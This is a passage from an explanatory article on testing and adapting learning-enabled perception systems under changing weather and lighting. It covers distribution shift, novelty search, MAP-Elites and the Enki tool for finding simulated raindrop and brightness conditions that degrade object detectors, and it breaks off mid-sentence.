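# Keeping learning-enabled systems dependable when the environment changes: self-adaptation, evolutionary search and novelty search

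## What goes wrong when a learned system meets conditions it was not trained for

A learning-enabled system is a machine or program in which at least one component gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. In a car with driver assistance, for example, the braking logic may be ordinary code while a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, interprets the camera image. The network's behaviour depends on its training data, and no developer can collect data for every condition that a car will meet. Conditions in operation may therefore differ from those in the training and test data, a problem engineers call environmental uncertainty. Research on keeping such systems dependable draws on two older fields. Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration while it runs, and evolutionary search looks for good candidates,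 such as informative test conditions, by repeatedly selecting, recombining and mutating a population of them.

Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, considers a vehicle whose object detector was trained only on images of clear weather. When it rains and a drop settles on the camera lens, the camera and software still work and the detector still returns an answer for every frame, but nobody has tested whether it can still detect a cyclist behind the drop.

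### Training, test data and two kinds of error

An object detector takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". Developers usually build one by supervised training. People label the objects in thousands of images, and a training program repeatedly runs the network on these images, measures how far its output is from the labels, and adjusts the network's internal values to reduce the error. The developers hold back some labelled images from training as test data and run the trained network on them.

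Two ratios summarise the result:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = correct detections ÷ all objects really present

Precision falls when a detector raises false alarms, and recall falls when it misses objects. The F-score combines the two as their harmonic mean. Langford trained a detector on 6,373 street images from KITTI, a public driving benchmark, and tested it on 1,108 held-out images. Precision was 77% and recall was 88%, for an F-score of 82%. For every 100 real objects, the detector found 88, missed 12 and drew about 26 false boxes.

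Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that a false alarm may stop a car that could have driven on, whereas a missed detection may end in a collision with a pedestrian. Recall, the share of pedestrians the system detects, is therefore the measure to watch when it starts to rain.

### Distribution shift

Held-out images usually come from the same recording cars and cameras as the training images, in much the same weather. Recall on the held-out images estimates recall under those conditions. A larger test set from the same source makes the estimate more precise but adds no evidence about recall on the images a car meets on a given rainy evening. If those images have a different distribution from the test images, this is called distribution shift. Ellis and colleagues warn that relying on test accuracy can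 lead to overconfidence, because doing so assumes that most future data will resemble past data.

Langford cites studies in which training and test images shared superficial statistical regularities, and networks learned to rely on those regularities instead of the content of the images. Such a network scores well on both sets, but its score partly reflects the regularities, which a change of weather can remove without changing where the pedestrians are.

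A detector that scores well in one setting can do worse when the lighting changes. For his small rover, Langford photographed people and deer in a controlled test area, trained the detector on 2,000 images and held back 500. The detector reached a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 94.8% in that area. In a later demonstration, detection got worse in dim light and when a bright light was behind the objects.

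Raindrops affect image classification less predictably than dim light does. Langford placed synthetic drops over pictures of a car and a deer, then tested them on a network that classifies small pictures into ten categories with 91% accuracy. Some drops left the classification correct, while others of a different size or in a different place caused a wrong label, and he could not tell beforehand which would.

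### How far performance falls

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured the loss on real weather. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from one driving dataset, BDD100K, and then tested them, without any further training, on fog, rain, snow and night images from another, ACDC. Their main score is mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1. It summarises precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds, averages over object classes, and accepts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one sufficiently. These are the results for YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score:

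| Condition | Test images | mAP50, all classes | Precision, people | Recall, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3,563 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Fog | 490 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Rain | 1,661 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Snow | 496 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Night | 487 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

All five detectors lost between 50% and 63% of their mAP50 at night, so the weakness is not specific to one design. For people, the loss is almost entirely in recall. In rain, YOLO11m found 42 of every 100 people instead of 55, but its detections of people were almost as likely to be correct as before.

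In the fog row, recall for people fell by ten points although the overall score did not drop, so a developer who read only the first column of scores would wrongly conclude that fog is harmless. The average held up partly because the score for buses rose, and the fog images contain only 23 buses.

Mahin and colleagues used different datasets for clear and bad weather, and had no clear-weather images from ACDC to compare with. Some of the loss may therefore come from differences in cameras or streets. *Impact of Environmental Conditions on YOLOv8-Based Traffic Sign Detection* avoids most of this problem with a narrower comparison between clear weather and real rain, on the same stretch of road and with the same camera configuration. It also finds substantially lower detection in the rain.

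Water on the lens itself appears to have a larger effect, but the evidence is much thinner. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) recorded a pedestrian with a car's camera for 100 seconds in each of several conditions. Their detector found the pedestrian in 100% of frames when the lens was dry and 8.3% in rain. Blowing air across the lens raised this to 41.6%. The detector, YOLOv4-tiny, is small and old, and the test covers a single scene, so the 8.3% figure doesn't predict how a modern car would perform. It does show that a wet lens can make a detector miss a pedestrian in most frames of an otherwise ordinary scene.

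When a detector loses recall, it gives the car no warning. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that missed objects leave no trace at run time. Mahin and colleagues also computed each detector's calibration error, which compares the confidence attached to its boxes with the share of those boxes that are correct. For YOLO11m, this error stayed at about 0.02 or below in every condition, including night. But the calculation excludes missed pedestrians because they have no boxes. Confidence scores can therefore match the accuracy of the boxes while nearly two thirds of the people are missing from the output.

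### Dependability, robustness and resilience

The vocabulary for these failures is older than learned components. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie defines dependability as the "delivery of service that can justifiably be trusted". He adds that a dependable system avoids failures that are unacceptably frequent or severe, so a system that fails now and then may still be dependable.

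By this criterion, a car can be dependable even if its network misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds him in the next. But a drop that stays still on the lens covers the same part of the view frame after frame, so later frames no longer make up for a miss. Laprie also distinguishes signalled failures from unsignalled ones. A camera that goes dark can trigger an alarm, but a missed pedestrian is an unsignalled failure, and the rest of the car keeps operating as if the road were empty.

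Laprie defines robustness as dependability that persists despite external faults, and resilience as dependability that persists "when facing functional, environmental, or technological, changes". He complains that for thirty years people had used "resilient" mostly as a synonym for "fault-tolerant". The changes may take seconds or years, and his definition doesn't specify who or what must respond to them. A car therefore counts as resilient if engineers release a better detector after a bad winter and the car stays dependable. *Enforcing Resilience in Cyber-physical Systems via Equilibrium Verification at Runtime* (Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra, 2023) adopts this broad definition for robots and other software-controlled machines.

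Langford defines resilience more narrowly than Laprie. He calls a system robust if it is less sensitive to noise in its environment, and resilient if it adapts itself during operation to prevent a failure when conditions become adverse. If developers retrain the detector with rainy images until it finds most cyclists behind a drop, they have made it more robust, and the car then drives through the rain without changing anything. A car that recognises the drop as dangerous, slows down and hands control to a person is resilient. Laprie's definition would count both cars as resilient if they stay dependable in the rain. Langford's distinction is more useful for sorting techniques, because making a detector more robust requires different tools from detecting that it has become unfit for use.

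### Known unknowns, and too many contexts to test

Langford calls the raindrop a known unknown for a detector whose training images all show clear weather. Developers can describe what a drop looks like. They do not know what it does to the detector. He writes the description as a function:

x′ = T(g, x)

Here x is a clear image, g lists the position, radius and blur of one raindrop, and x′ is the same image with that drop on the lens. Each setting of g is one operating context. A developer can use T to turn any labelled clear image into a labelled rainy one and measure the effect on the learned system.

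The quality of T limits what the developer learns. Langford's simulated drops are hemispherical and stationary, and they may leave out light that a real drop would bend into the camera from outside its view. He assumes that the reality gap, the difference between simulation and the world, is small enough to ignore for his purpose, though this assumption can be tested.

Conditions that nobody thought to describe are harder to handle. Laprie (2007), in *Resilience*, distinguishes foreseen changes, such as a new software version, from foreseeable ones, such as new kinds of hardware, and unforeseen ones, such as new types of threat. No one can write T for an unforeseen condition, so simulating with T will not reveal it. Methods that search through simulated conditions can measure the effects of known unknowns, but they offer no such guarantee for unforeseen conditions.

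Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical, even for a single known unknown such as drops on a lens. One drop has four values (horizontal position, vertical position, radius and blur), and trying 20 settings of each gives 160,000 contexts. Testing the detector on 1,108 images in each context takes about 177 million runs, or three weeks at an assumed speed of 100 images per second. With two drops there are about 12.8 billion distinct pairs, and the same procedure would take some 4,500 years, even without fog or a low sun.

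A system's own settings multiply the number of conditions to test. Camilli and colleagues list nine variables for a search-and-rescue robot. Four are settings, such as cruise speed and video quality, and five describe the surroundings, including smoke, the size of obstacles and light from 40 to 120,000 lux. High speed or poor video may be harmless in clear air but break a safety requirement in heavy rain or smoke, so testing one variable at a time would miss such failures. Camilli and colleagues conclude that testing every combination is often infeasible. Ellis and colleagues report that formal methods, which try to prove properties of a system by covering all its possible states, face the same obstacle because the number of states grows too fast for the proofs to scale.

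### From self-managing software to learned components

Engineers began to build software that copes with change well before neural networks entered cars. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, traces the field to the late 1990s, when Oreizy and colleagues described software that detects changes and reorganises its own structure in response. Around the same time IBM launched its autonomic computing initiative, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious effort. IBM wanted computing systems that would manage themselves in a similar way from high-level goals. In the common design, a managed system does the work and a managing system monitors and adjusts it. In a typical application, the managed system is a network of battery-powered sensors, and the managing system keeps data loss and energy use within limits.

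The other strand came from automated testing. Langford describes tools such as EvoSuite and Sapienz, which evolve test cases for ordinary programs towards a measurable goal, such as running as much of the program's code as possible. That goal loses most of its value for a neural network, because almost the same code runs for every image and the differences are in the numbers.

Betty Cheng, who supervised Langford's dissertation, connects the two strands in *Search-Based Software Engineering for Learning-Enabled Self-Adaptive Systems* (2023). Drawing on more than two decades of work on adaptive systems, she argues that developers should engineer, verify and maintain learning-enabled systems as rigorously as other software. She names three sources of uncertainty: the physical environment, the computing environment with its network loads and attacks, and the components themselves, which may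 interact in unexpected ways after a reconfiguration. Adaptation alone may therefore not be enough, because each adaptation can introduce new problems.

Laprie argued that systems under continuous change need checks in operation as well as before deployment. For the car in the rain, developers can search before deployment for simulated drops that alter the detector's behaviour. One way to do this is novelty search, a form of evolutionary search that rewards behaviour unlike anything found so far. They can then use the drops they find to retrain the detector and to train a behaviour oracle, a second model that predicts from the current image how well the detector will perform. This prediction serves as a warning, since the detector gives none when it misses a pedestrian. On the road, a control loop known as MAPE-K uses the prediction to choose a response, such as slowing down or handing over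 to a driver. Faults in each step carry over to the next. If the simulated drops differ from real ones in a way that matters to the detector, the oracle learns from the wrong examples, and the car may keep its speed when it should brake.

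## Novelty search: looking for different behaviour instead of the worst case

A developer who can simulate raindrops still has to choose which ones to try. Trying them all takes too long, and the drops that matter may be a small share of the total. The simplest approach is to pick settings at random. An evolutionary algorithm instead uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm with an unusual rule for scoring those results.

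### How an evolutionary algorithm works

The developer first encodes each candidate as a list of numbers, called a genome. In Langford's encoding of a raindrop, (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02) stands for a slightly blurred drop in the centre of the image, with a radius a tenth of the image's size. The algorithm starts with a population of random genomes and repeats four steps:

1. It evaluates every candidate. For a raindrop, this means adding the drop to a sample of images, running the network on them and turning the result into a score.
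2. It selects parents. In tournament selection, it compares a few candidates at a time and lets the higher-scoring ones reproduce.
3. It recombines the parents by crossover. Single-point crossover joins the start of one genome to the end of another. Cutting the drop above after its second value and attaching the end of (0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5), a large and blurry drop in the centre.
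4. It mutates the offspring. Creep mutation moves some of the numbers up or down by a small random amount, so 0.7 might become 0.74.

The offspring then go through the same steps. Over many generations, the population tends to move towards genomes that score well. In most evolutionary algorithms, the score, called fitness, measures progress towards a goal. A tester looking for failures might use the share of objects the detector misses as the fitness score.

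### How a goal can mislead the search

A search that rewards missed objects would probably soon favour large drops in the centre of the image, because they cover the most road users. The population would fill with near copies of one such drop. A smaller drop that makes the detector fail in a different way might lie among harmless settings, and the intermediate candidates leading to it would keep losing tournaments. The large central drop is then a local optimum, because every small change to it lowers the score, even if better candidates exist elsewhere.

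Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, call this problem deception and propose removing the goal from the score. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates and leaves the rest of the evolutionary algorithm unchanged. Older methods also tried to keep populations varied, for example by making similar candidates compete, but fitness still guided the search.

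*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates deception with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push the fingers together. A score based on the distance between the fingers would penalise this necessary step.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in a maze within a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest walls and four indicate the direction of the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into movement. They evolved the network with NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

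The experiment compared three selection rules, with all other settings the same. The first rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. The second rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished. The third assigned scores at random, as a control. Both mazes contain dead ends near the goal, and in the harder one a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it. Each combination of rule and maze had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations.

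| Maze | Selection rule | Runs that reached the goal | Mean evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Closeness to goal | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Closeness to goal | 3 | not given |
| Hard | Random | 4 | not given |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection. The paper later reports four successes instead of three, which doesn't change the conclusion. The number of evaluations varied a lot between runs. For novelty search in the medium maze, the standard deviation was 20,447, larger than the mean.

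A second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot, with 50 runs per method. Controllers rewarded for distance walked 2.88 metres on average in 15 seconds, and those rewarded for novelty walked 4.04 metres. The best walkers covered 6.8 and 13.7 metres respectively. Early in either search, almost every controller falls over. A distance score favours falling as far forward as possible, which is a poor starting point for learning to walk. Novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall, so a controller that takes a step gets a high score.

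In both tasks, the experiments measure how well each method reaches a goal, but a tester usually wants a collection of conditions that affect the system in different ways. The maze results are good evidence that a plausible goal can obstruct a search, but much weaker evidence that the candidates collected along the way make a good test set, since Lehman and Stanley did not use them as one.

### The novelty score and the archive

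To score novelty, the algorithm needs a numerical description of what each candidate did, called its behaviour vector. In the maze this was the robot's final position. For a network under test, it could be the pair (accuracy, neuron coverage), where neuron coverage is the share of the network's neurons that become active on the test images. The novelty of a candidate with behaviour vector p is

novelty(p) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ k

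where d₁ to dₖ are the distances from p to its k nearest neighbours. Langford uses k = 3 and takes the neighbours from an archive, a stored set of the most mutually different candidates found so far. Lehman and Stanley use k = 15 and include the current population as well as the archive. They cite a replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret in which this worked better than comparing candidates with the archive alone.

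Suppose that the archive holds four behaviour vectors: (0.90, 0.80), (0.88, 0.78), (0.60, 0.70) and (0.30, 0.40). With k = 3, three new candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Distances to the three nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.89, 0.79) | 0.01, 0.01, 0.30 | 0.11 |
| (0.45, 0.50) | 0.18, 0.25, 0.51 | 0.31 |
| (0.75, 0.40) | 0.34, 0.40, 0.43 | 0.39 |

The first candidate lies between two archived vectors and adds almost nothing new. The second scores nearly three times as high. Its accuracy is also much lower, but low accuracy does not itself raise the score. The third candidate scores highest even though the network gets 75% of the images right under that condition, because no archived vector combines fairly high accuracy with low coverage.

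The value of k affects the ranking of near duplicates. Almost all of the first candidate's score of 0.11 comes from its third neighbour, and with k = 1 the score would be only 0.01. In a small archive, a large k can therefore make a redundant candidate look more novel than it is.

Candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold join the archive. When the archive is full, Langford's algorithm removes the entries that contribute least to the archive's diversity. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, the archive has room for four entries, and (0.45, 0.50) is the only newcomer. If the algorithm measures contribution with the same novelty score, it removes (0.88, 0.78), which has the lowest score of the five, 0.28. The archive still covers that kind of behaviour because the nearby entry (0.90, 0.80) remains. When Langford ran this procedure on simulated raindrops for 50 generations, the mean novelty in the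 archive rose and the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed, which suggests that the entries were spreading out more evenly.

Lehman and Stanley let their archive grow by default, which makes the search for nearest neighbours slower as the run goes on. In a separate test they capped it at 250 entries, with each new entry overwriting the oldest. All 40 runs still solved the hard maze, in 38,324 evaluations on average, which was not statistically significantly different from the original result. For a network under test, the neighbour search probably takes little time compared with the evaluations, because each evaluation means running the network on a whole sample of images.

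### Different inputs or different behaviour

Many raindrops that look different have the same effect on the network. A hundred small drops scattered over the sky may leave every detection unchanged, so most tests in a set that includes them all are redundant. Measuring distance between genomes would take less computation, because the algorithm could spread raindrops evenly over position, size and blur without running the network, but it could not identify these redundant tests.

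The opposite case, in which a slight change to a drop causes a large change in the network's output, matters more for safety. A search for varied inputs would discard the altered drop as a near duplicate of the original, whereas a search for varied behaviour keeps both. Langford chose diversity of behaviour for this reason. In one of his runs, the archive began as a random assortment of drops, and after 30 generations it held mainly large drops near the centre. The drops looked more alike than at the start, but the network's accuracy varied more widely across them.

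Searching for diverse behaviour can discard conditions that a developer needs to know about. If a raindrop and a dark scene both produce the vector (0.45, 0.50), the search treats the second as redundant, even though wiping the lens would help with only one of them. Searching each type of condition separately avoids this loss but takes more runs.

### Loki: novelty search for adaptive systems

Researchers used novelty search to test adaptive systems before they applied it to deep neural networks. In *Automatically Exploring How Uncertainty Impacts Behavior of Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, Ramirez, Jensen and colleagues introduced Loki, a tool that looks for combinations of conditions that change how such a system behaves. An adaptive system uses sensor readings to decide whether it is meeting its requirements and whether to reconfigure itself. Noise in these readings can make it reconfigure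 when it does not need to, or fail to do so when it should.

In Loki, a genome describes a set of system and environmental conditions, such as the noise on each sensor, and the behaviour vector records how the simulated system responds. Cheng, McKinley and colleagues (2011), in *Bio-Inspired Techniques to Support High-Assurance Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, describe two kinds of result. In the first, the system violates a requirement. In the second, which they call a latent behaviour, the system meets its requirements but in an unexpected and possibly unwanted way. A car might keep its required distance from the vehicle ahead by braking and accelerating hard every few seconds. A search that rewarded only violations could discard this case, and the engineers might never learn that their requirements allow it.

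Cheng and colleagues applied Loki to a simulated vehicle with adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and collision avoidance, and report that it found both kinds of behaviour. They do not say how many behaviours it found or how much computing it took, so their account shows that the approach can work but not how efficient it is.

In *Applying Evolutionary Computation Techniques to Address Environmental Uncertainty in Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, Ramirez (2013) applied Loki to a network that copies data between remote sites while links fail and messages arrive late, corrupted or not at all. Some of the conditions Loki found split the network into disconnected parts and caused a requirement violation. Ramirez then revised the system's goal model, the tree of requirements that the software checks itself against, and measured again how well the system met its main goal under the archived conditions.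 An archive can serve as a regression test after a redesign, but its entries were novel relative to the old design, so they may miss weak points in the new one. Langford later built a similar tool, Enki, for neural networks.

### What the behaviour measures leave out

Novelty search can only find differences that the behaviour vector records. Lehman and Stanley tested this by replacing the robot's final position with a single number, its final distance from the goal. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39. Robots at opposite ends of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so a robot that had found a promising new route could be recorded as identical to one stuck in a dead end.

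The fog results of Mahin and colleagues suggest that the same thing could happen with an object detector, because recall for people fell while the overall score held steady. A search that used only the overall score would treat fog as almost the same behaviour as clear weather and could discard it. Adding recall for people as a separate entry would preserve the difference.

Low precision does much less harm than a poor choice of measure. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into squares and treated all robots in the same square as identical. With a four-by-four grid, the algorithm could distinguish only 16 behaviours and needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the usual number. Grids of eight by eight or finer caused little or no loss. Even a coarse grid only groups robots that are near each other.

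Adding every available measure creates a problem of scale. Langford's behaviour vectors can include a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. If two conditions differ in the state of 100 neurons, these entries alone put them at a distance of 10. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so it alone can put them at a distance of at most 1. Unless the developer weights the entries suitably, the search will mostly explore patterns of neuron activity, and accuracy will hardly affect the ranking.

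### Large spaces and irrelevant cases

Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, which gave a behaviour vector of 400 numbers. They found no significant loss of performance, even though a longer vector describes many more possible behaviours. They suggest that NEAT helps, because it tries simple networks first and erratic behaviour usually requires complex ones. That explanation does not apply to raindrops, whose genomes have four numbers throughout the search. But those numbers have fixed ranges, which limits the variety of behaviour they can produce, however long the vector is.

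Novelty search usually failed when the space had no boundaries. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could earn high novelty scores by wandering off into empty space in slightly different directions. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal instead did not help, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs, which is not significantly different. A tester has more control over the boundaries than the robot's designers had, because accuracy and coverage always lie between 0 and 1 and the developer sets the limits for each condition.

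Those limits still allow useless cases. Langford's brightness setting runs from the original image down to complete black, and no detector can find a pedestrian in a black picture. Novelty search limits the waste because, once one such case is in the archive, others with the same behaviour score close to zero. With several behaviour measures, however, a detector may fail in many distinct ways on images that no camera would produce.

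An archive also can't be used to estimate how often a system will fail, because the search collects unusual behaviour without regard to how likely the conditions are. If 20 of 50 archived raindrops cause serious errors, it does not follow that 40% of real raindrops will. To estimate a failure rate, a developer would have to sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur on the road, which requires weather data.

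### Combining novelty with a goal

Chidambaran, Behjat and Chowdhury (2018), in *Multi-criteria Evolution of Neural Network Topologies*, question whether the benefits of novelty search generalise, since it ignores performance almost completely. They list several earlier attempts to reintroduce performance into the search. These attempts deal with evolving robot controllers and other networks, but a tester can adapt them by using the error rate (1 − accuracy) as the goal.

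One method is a weighted sum of the two scores. Applied with equal weights to the three candidates from the example above, it gives:

| Candidate | Novelty | Share of errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.89, 0.79) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| (0.45, 0.50) | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| (0.75, 0.40) | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The second candidate now overtakes the third. If the weight on errors were small enough, the third would stay ahead, so the result depends on this weight, which the developer has to choose with little guidance.

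Another method sets a minimum requirement and searches for novelty only among candidates that meet it. A rule that accuracy must be below 0.6 would leave only the second candidate. For testing, a plausibility rule may be more useful, such as requiring that a person can still recognise the objects in the altered image. This would exclude black pictures without pushing the search towards any particular failure.

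Multi-objective search avoids fixed weights by keeping every candidate that no other candidate beats on both scores. Here it would keep the second and third candidates and drop the first. Lehman and Stanley report that in Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, novelty alone reached solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. This makes sense because novelty search does not reward refining a solution it has already found. A tester could use novelty search to find different types of failure, then a goal-driven search to find the mildest condition that causes each.

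Chidambaran and colleagues combined performance with experience gain, which counts the different local surroundings a robot encounters during a mission. In simulations of two small ground robots, networks evolved with both criteria performed better in unseen scenarios than networks evolved for performance alone. Experience gain differs from novelty because it rewards varied experience within a mission rather than behaviour unlike that of other candidates. The result supports combining exploration with a goal, but does not directly test novelty search. Mixed scores can also reintroduce deception, because selection again depends partly on progress towards a goal.

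### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

In quality-diversity search, candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. Each candidate only has to be the best of its kind, so selecting for a goal cannot make the whole population converge on one solution. Mouret and Jeff Clune described the best-known version, MAP-Elites, in 2015.

The developer chooses two or more behaviour measures and a separate measure of quality, then divides the ranges of the behaviour measures into a grid. After placing some random candidates in the grid, the algorithm repeatedly picks a stored candidate, mutates it, evaluates the result and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. It stores the new candidate there if the cell is empty or if the new candidate has higher quality than the current one. The result is a map of the best candidate found for each type of behaviour. Researchers have used such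 maps to generate driving tests and to give robots a set of alternative movements to use after damage.

For raindrops, the axes could be accuracy and neuron coverage, and smaller drops could count as higher quality. Each cell would then hold the smallest drop known to cause that behaviour. This is useful because a tiny drop that halves accuracy is more worrying than a huge one that does the same. Novelty search rejected the candidate (0.89, 0.79), but in a grid with cells 0.1 wide, it would share a cell with (0.88, 0.78) and replace it if its drop were smaller.

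The cell boundaries are arbitrary. The vectors (0.90, 0.80) and (0.88, 0.78) are only 0.03 apart but fall into different cells, while (0.81, 0.71) and (0.89, 0.79), four times as far apart, fall into the same cell, so only one can be kept. The grid also grows quickly, since ten divisions per measure give 100 cells for two measures and a million for six. If each evaluation runs a detector on hundreds of images, most of them will stay empty. Later variants divide the behaviour space into a fixed number of regions instead, which limits the size of the map but makes each region coarser as the developer adds measures.

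## Finding weather and lighting conditions that disturb a trained network

Langford and Cheng built Enki, which applies novelty search to neural networks without a goal or a grid. Langford calls it a black-box tool because the search requires only a list of measurements, although two of the three kinds of measurement he uses for neural networks come from inside the network.

### From a clear image to an archive of 50 conditions

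The developer supplies the transformation x′ = T(g, x) and an allowed range for each value in the context g. Langford wrote T for raindrops with ray tracing, which computes each pixel by following the path of the light that reaches it. He used standard functions from an image library for brightness and contrast. A setting of 1 leaves the image unchanged, while brightness 0 turns it black and contrast 0 turns it uniformly grey.

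He ran Enki on the KITTI street detector, which normally has 88% recall, and on the network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the CIFAR-10 benchmark into ten categories with 91% accuracy. A simulated drop can appear anywhere in the image. Its radius can be up to 123 pixels on the street images, which are 1,242 pixels wide and 375 high, and up to 9 pixels on the CIFAR-10 pictures.

Enki rescales the values in g to between 0 and 1 and uses them as the genome. It starts with ten random contexts and breeds ten new ones in each of 50 generations, using tournaments of three. Each value in an offspring has a 14% chance of mutating, by at most 20% of its range. To evaluate a context, Enki applies it to a sample of clear training images and records the network's behaviour vector. The archive holds up to 50 contexts. A run evaluates about 500 contexts, compared with 160,000 in the full raindrop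 grid.

The behaviour vector can hold an F-score for each category of object, the network's neuron coverage, and its activation pattern, which records each neuron as active (1) or inactive (0). Langford prefers separate F-scores to overall accuracy because accuracy can mislead when some categories are much more common than others. The activation pattern is by far the longest part, so its weight in the novelty score matters most. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues count 532,490 neurons in a 56-layer CIFAR-10 network, which is related to Langford's 20-layer one but larger (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, 2020).

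### What the raindrop search found

Enki's raindrop archive filled up with large drops near the centre, probably because small drops near the edge all leave accuracy close to normal, so one or two can represent them all. The effect of a large central drop depends on its exact size and position, so the archive has room for many versions.

The preference for the centre may depend partly on the kind of image. A CIFAR-10 image shows a single object, usually near the middle, and the largest drop covers a quarter of the image. On a street image, the largest drop covers a tenth of the area, and a pedestrian may be stepping off the kerb near the edge. The preference is a reason to test central drops carefully, but drops elsewhere may still be harmful.

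Because Enki applies each context to a whole sample of images, it gives the developer a general description of the kind of water drop that causes trouble. Many other test generators alter one image at a time until the network makes a mistake, and it is harder to tell from the resulting collection of images what size of drop causes trouble. The description is also useful when nobody trusts the simulation. Langford suggests putting real water drops on the lens, in the sizes and places that Enki identified, and taking new photographs.

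### Enki against random conditions and DeepTest

To test whether the search was worthwhile, Langford altered the held-out test images in three ways: with contexts from Enki's archive, with contexts drawn at random, and with alterations chosen by DeepTest, an earlier tool that searches for images that activate more of the network's neurons. He ran each comparison at least ten times. The table shows how many percentage points lower the original networks scored on Enki's images than on the others.

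| Condition | CIFAR-10 accuracy, against random | CIFAR-10 accuracy, against DeepTest | KITTI recall, against random | KITTI recall, against DeepTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52.8 | 50.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Contrast | 48.4 | 44.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Raindrop | 17.9 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| All combined | 37.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Enki's images were harder in every comparison. The differences are all statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01), so they are unlikely to be due to the random numbers used in each trial, but not all of them are large. For combined conditions on KITTI, the difference between Enki and DeepTest is 0.99 points, or about one more missed object in every hundred.

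DeepTest's results on KITTI were mixed. Its images were easier for the detector than random ones when only brightness or contrast varied, by about three and five points respectively, but about four points harder when all the conditions varied together. DeepTest was designed to combine several alterations in one image, which may explain why it did better when more conditions varied. Enki had to explore six settings instead of four, and if it kept to 500 contexts, it covered that larger space more thinly.

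Random sampling has no target and DeepTest is guided by neuron activity, so neither searches for failures directly. A search that rewarded missed objects would be a stronger baseline on average recall, but the experiment does not include one. Average recall is also an odd way to judge novelty search, which aims for variety. Langford's plots of individual contexts show that variety more directly. Random contexts cluster where coverage and accuracy are both high, while Enki's spread more evenly over both, so a developer who tests with Enki's contexts sees the network at many levels of performance.

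### Images with no information left

At brightness 0, every CIFAR-10 picture is the same black square. The network gives them all the same label and gets 10% right, because each category makes up a tenth of the test pictures. Settings just above zero are hardly better, because at 1% brightness the 256 levels of an ordinary digital image shrink to three or four.

The large CIFAR-10 brightness gap suggests that Enki's archive contained many near-black images. Random darkening can hardly raise accuracy above 91%, so a gap of 52.8 points means that accuracy on Enki's images averaged about 38% or lower. Contexts spread evenly between 10% and 91% accuracy would average about 50%, so the archive must have leaned towards very dark images. Only about one random setting in ten has a brightness below 0.1. A developer learns little from finding that a test set with more near-black images is harder.

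On KITTI the gaps are smaller, and a few useless contexts could account for them. Suppose each test set has 50 equally weighted contexts, and the detector finds 88% of objects in four of them. Replacing those four with black images, in which it finds nothing, lowers average recall by 7 points, which is more than the brightness gap between Enki and random sampling. Replacing two would be enough to account for the contrast gap. The averages alone don't show whether Enki found a few useless contexts or a broad set of realistic failures.

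The raindrop results are more convincing. A drop with a limited radius leaves most of the image visible, and on KITTI no single drop could bring recall close to zero across a whole set of street scenes. The gap of about seven points to both competing methods must come from drops that are worse for the detector in many images. Some drops will still make unfair tests, since one 246 pixels across can cover a pedestrian completely. For retraining, Langford recommends leaving such images out of the training data, and the same rule would make sense for tests.

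### A limit based on what people can see

The simplest repair would be to raise the lower limit on brightness from 0 to, say, 0.2, but the effect of a fixed limit depends on the image. At 20% brightness, a daytime street may still be clear, while an evening scene may already be too dark to make out. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, limit the visible effect of the change instead. They require that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

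They measure the effect with a score called visual change, which compares the altered image with the original:

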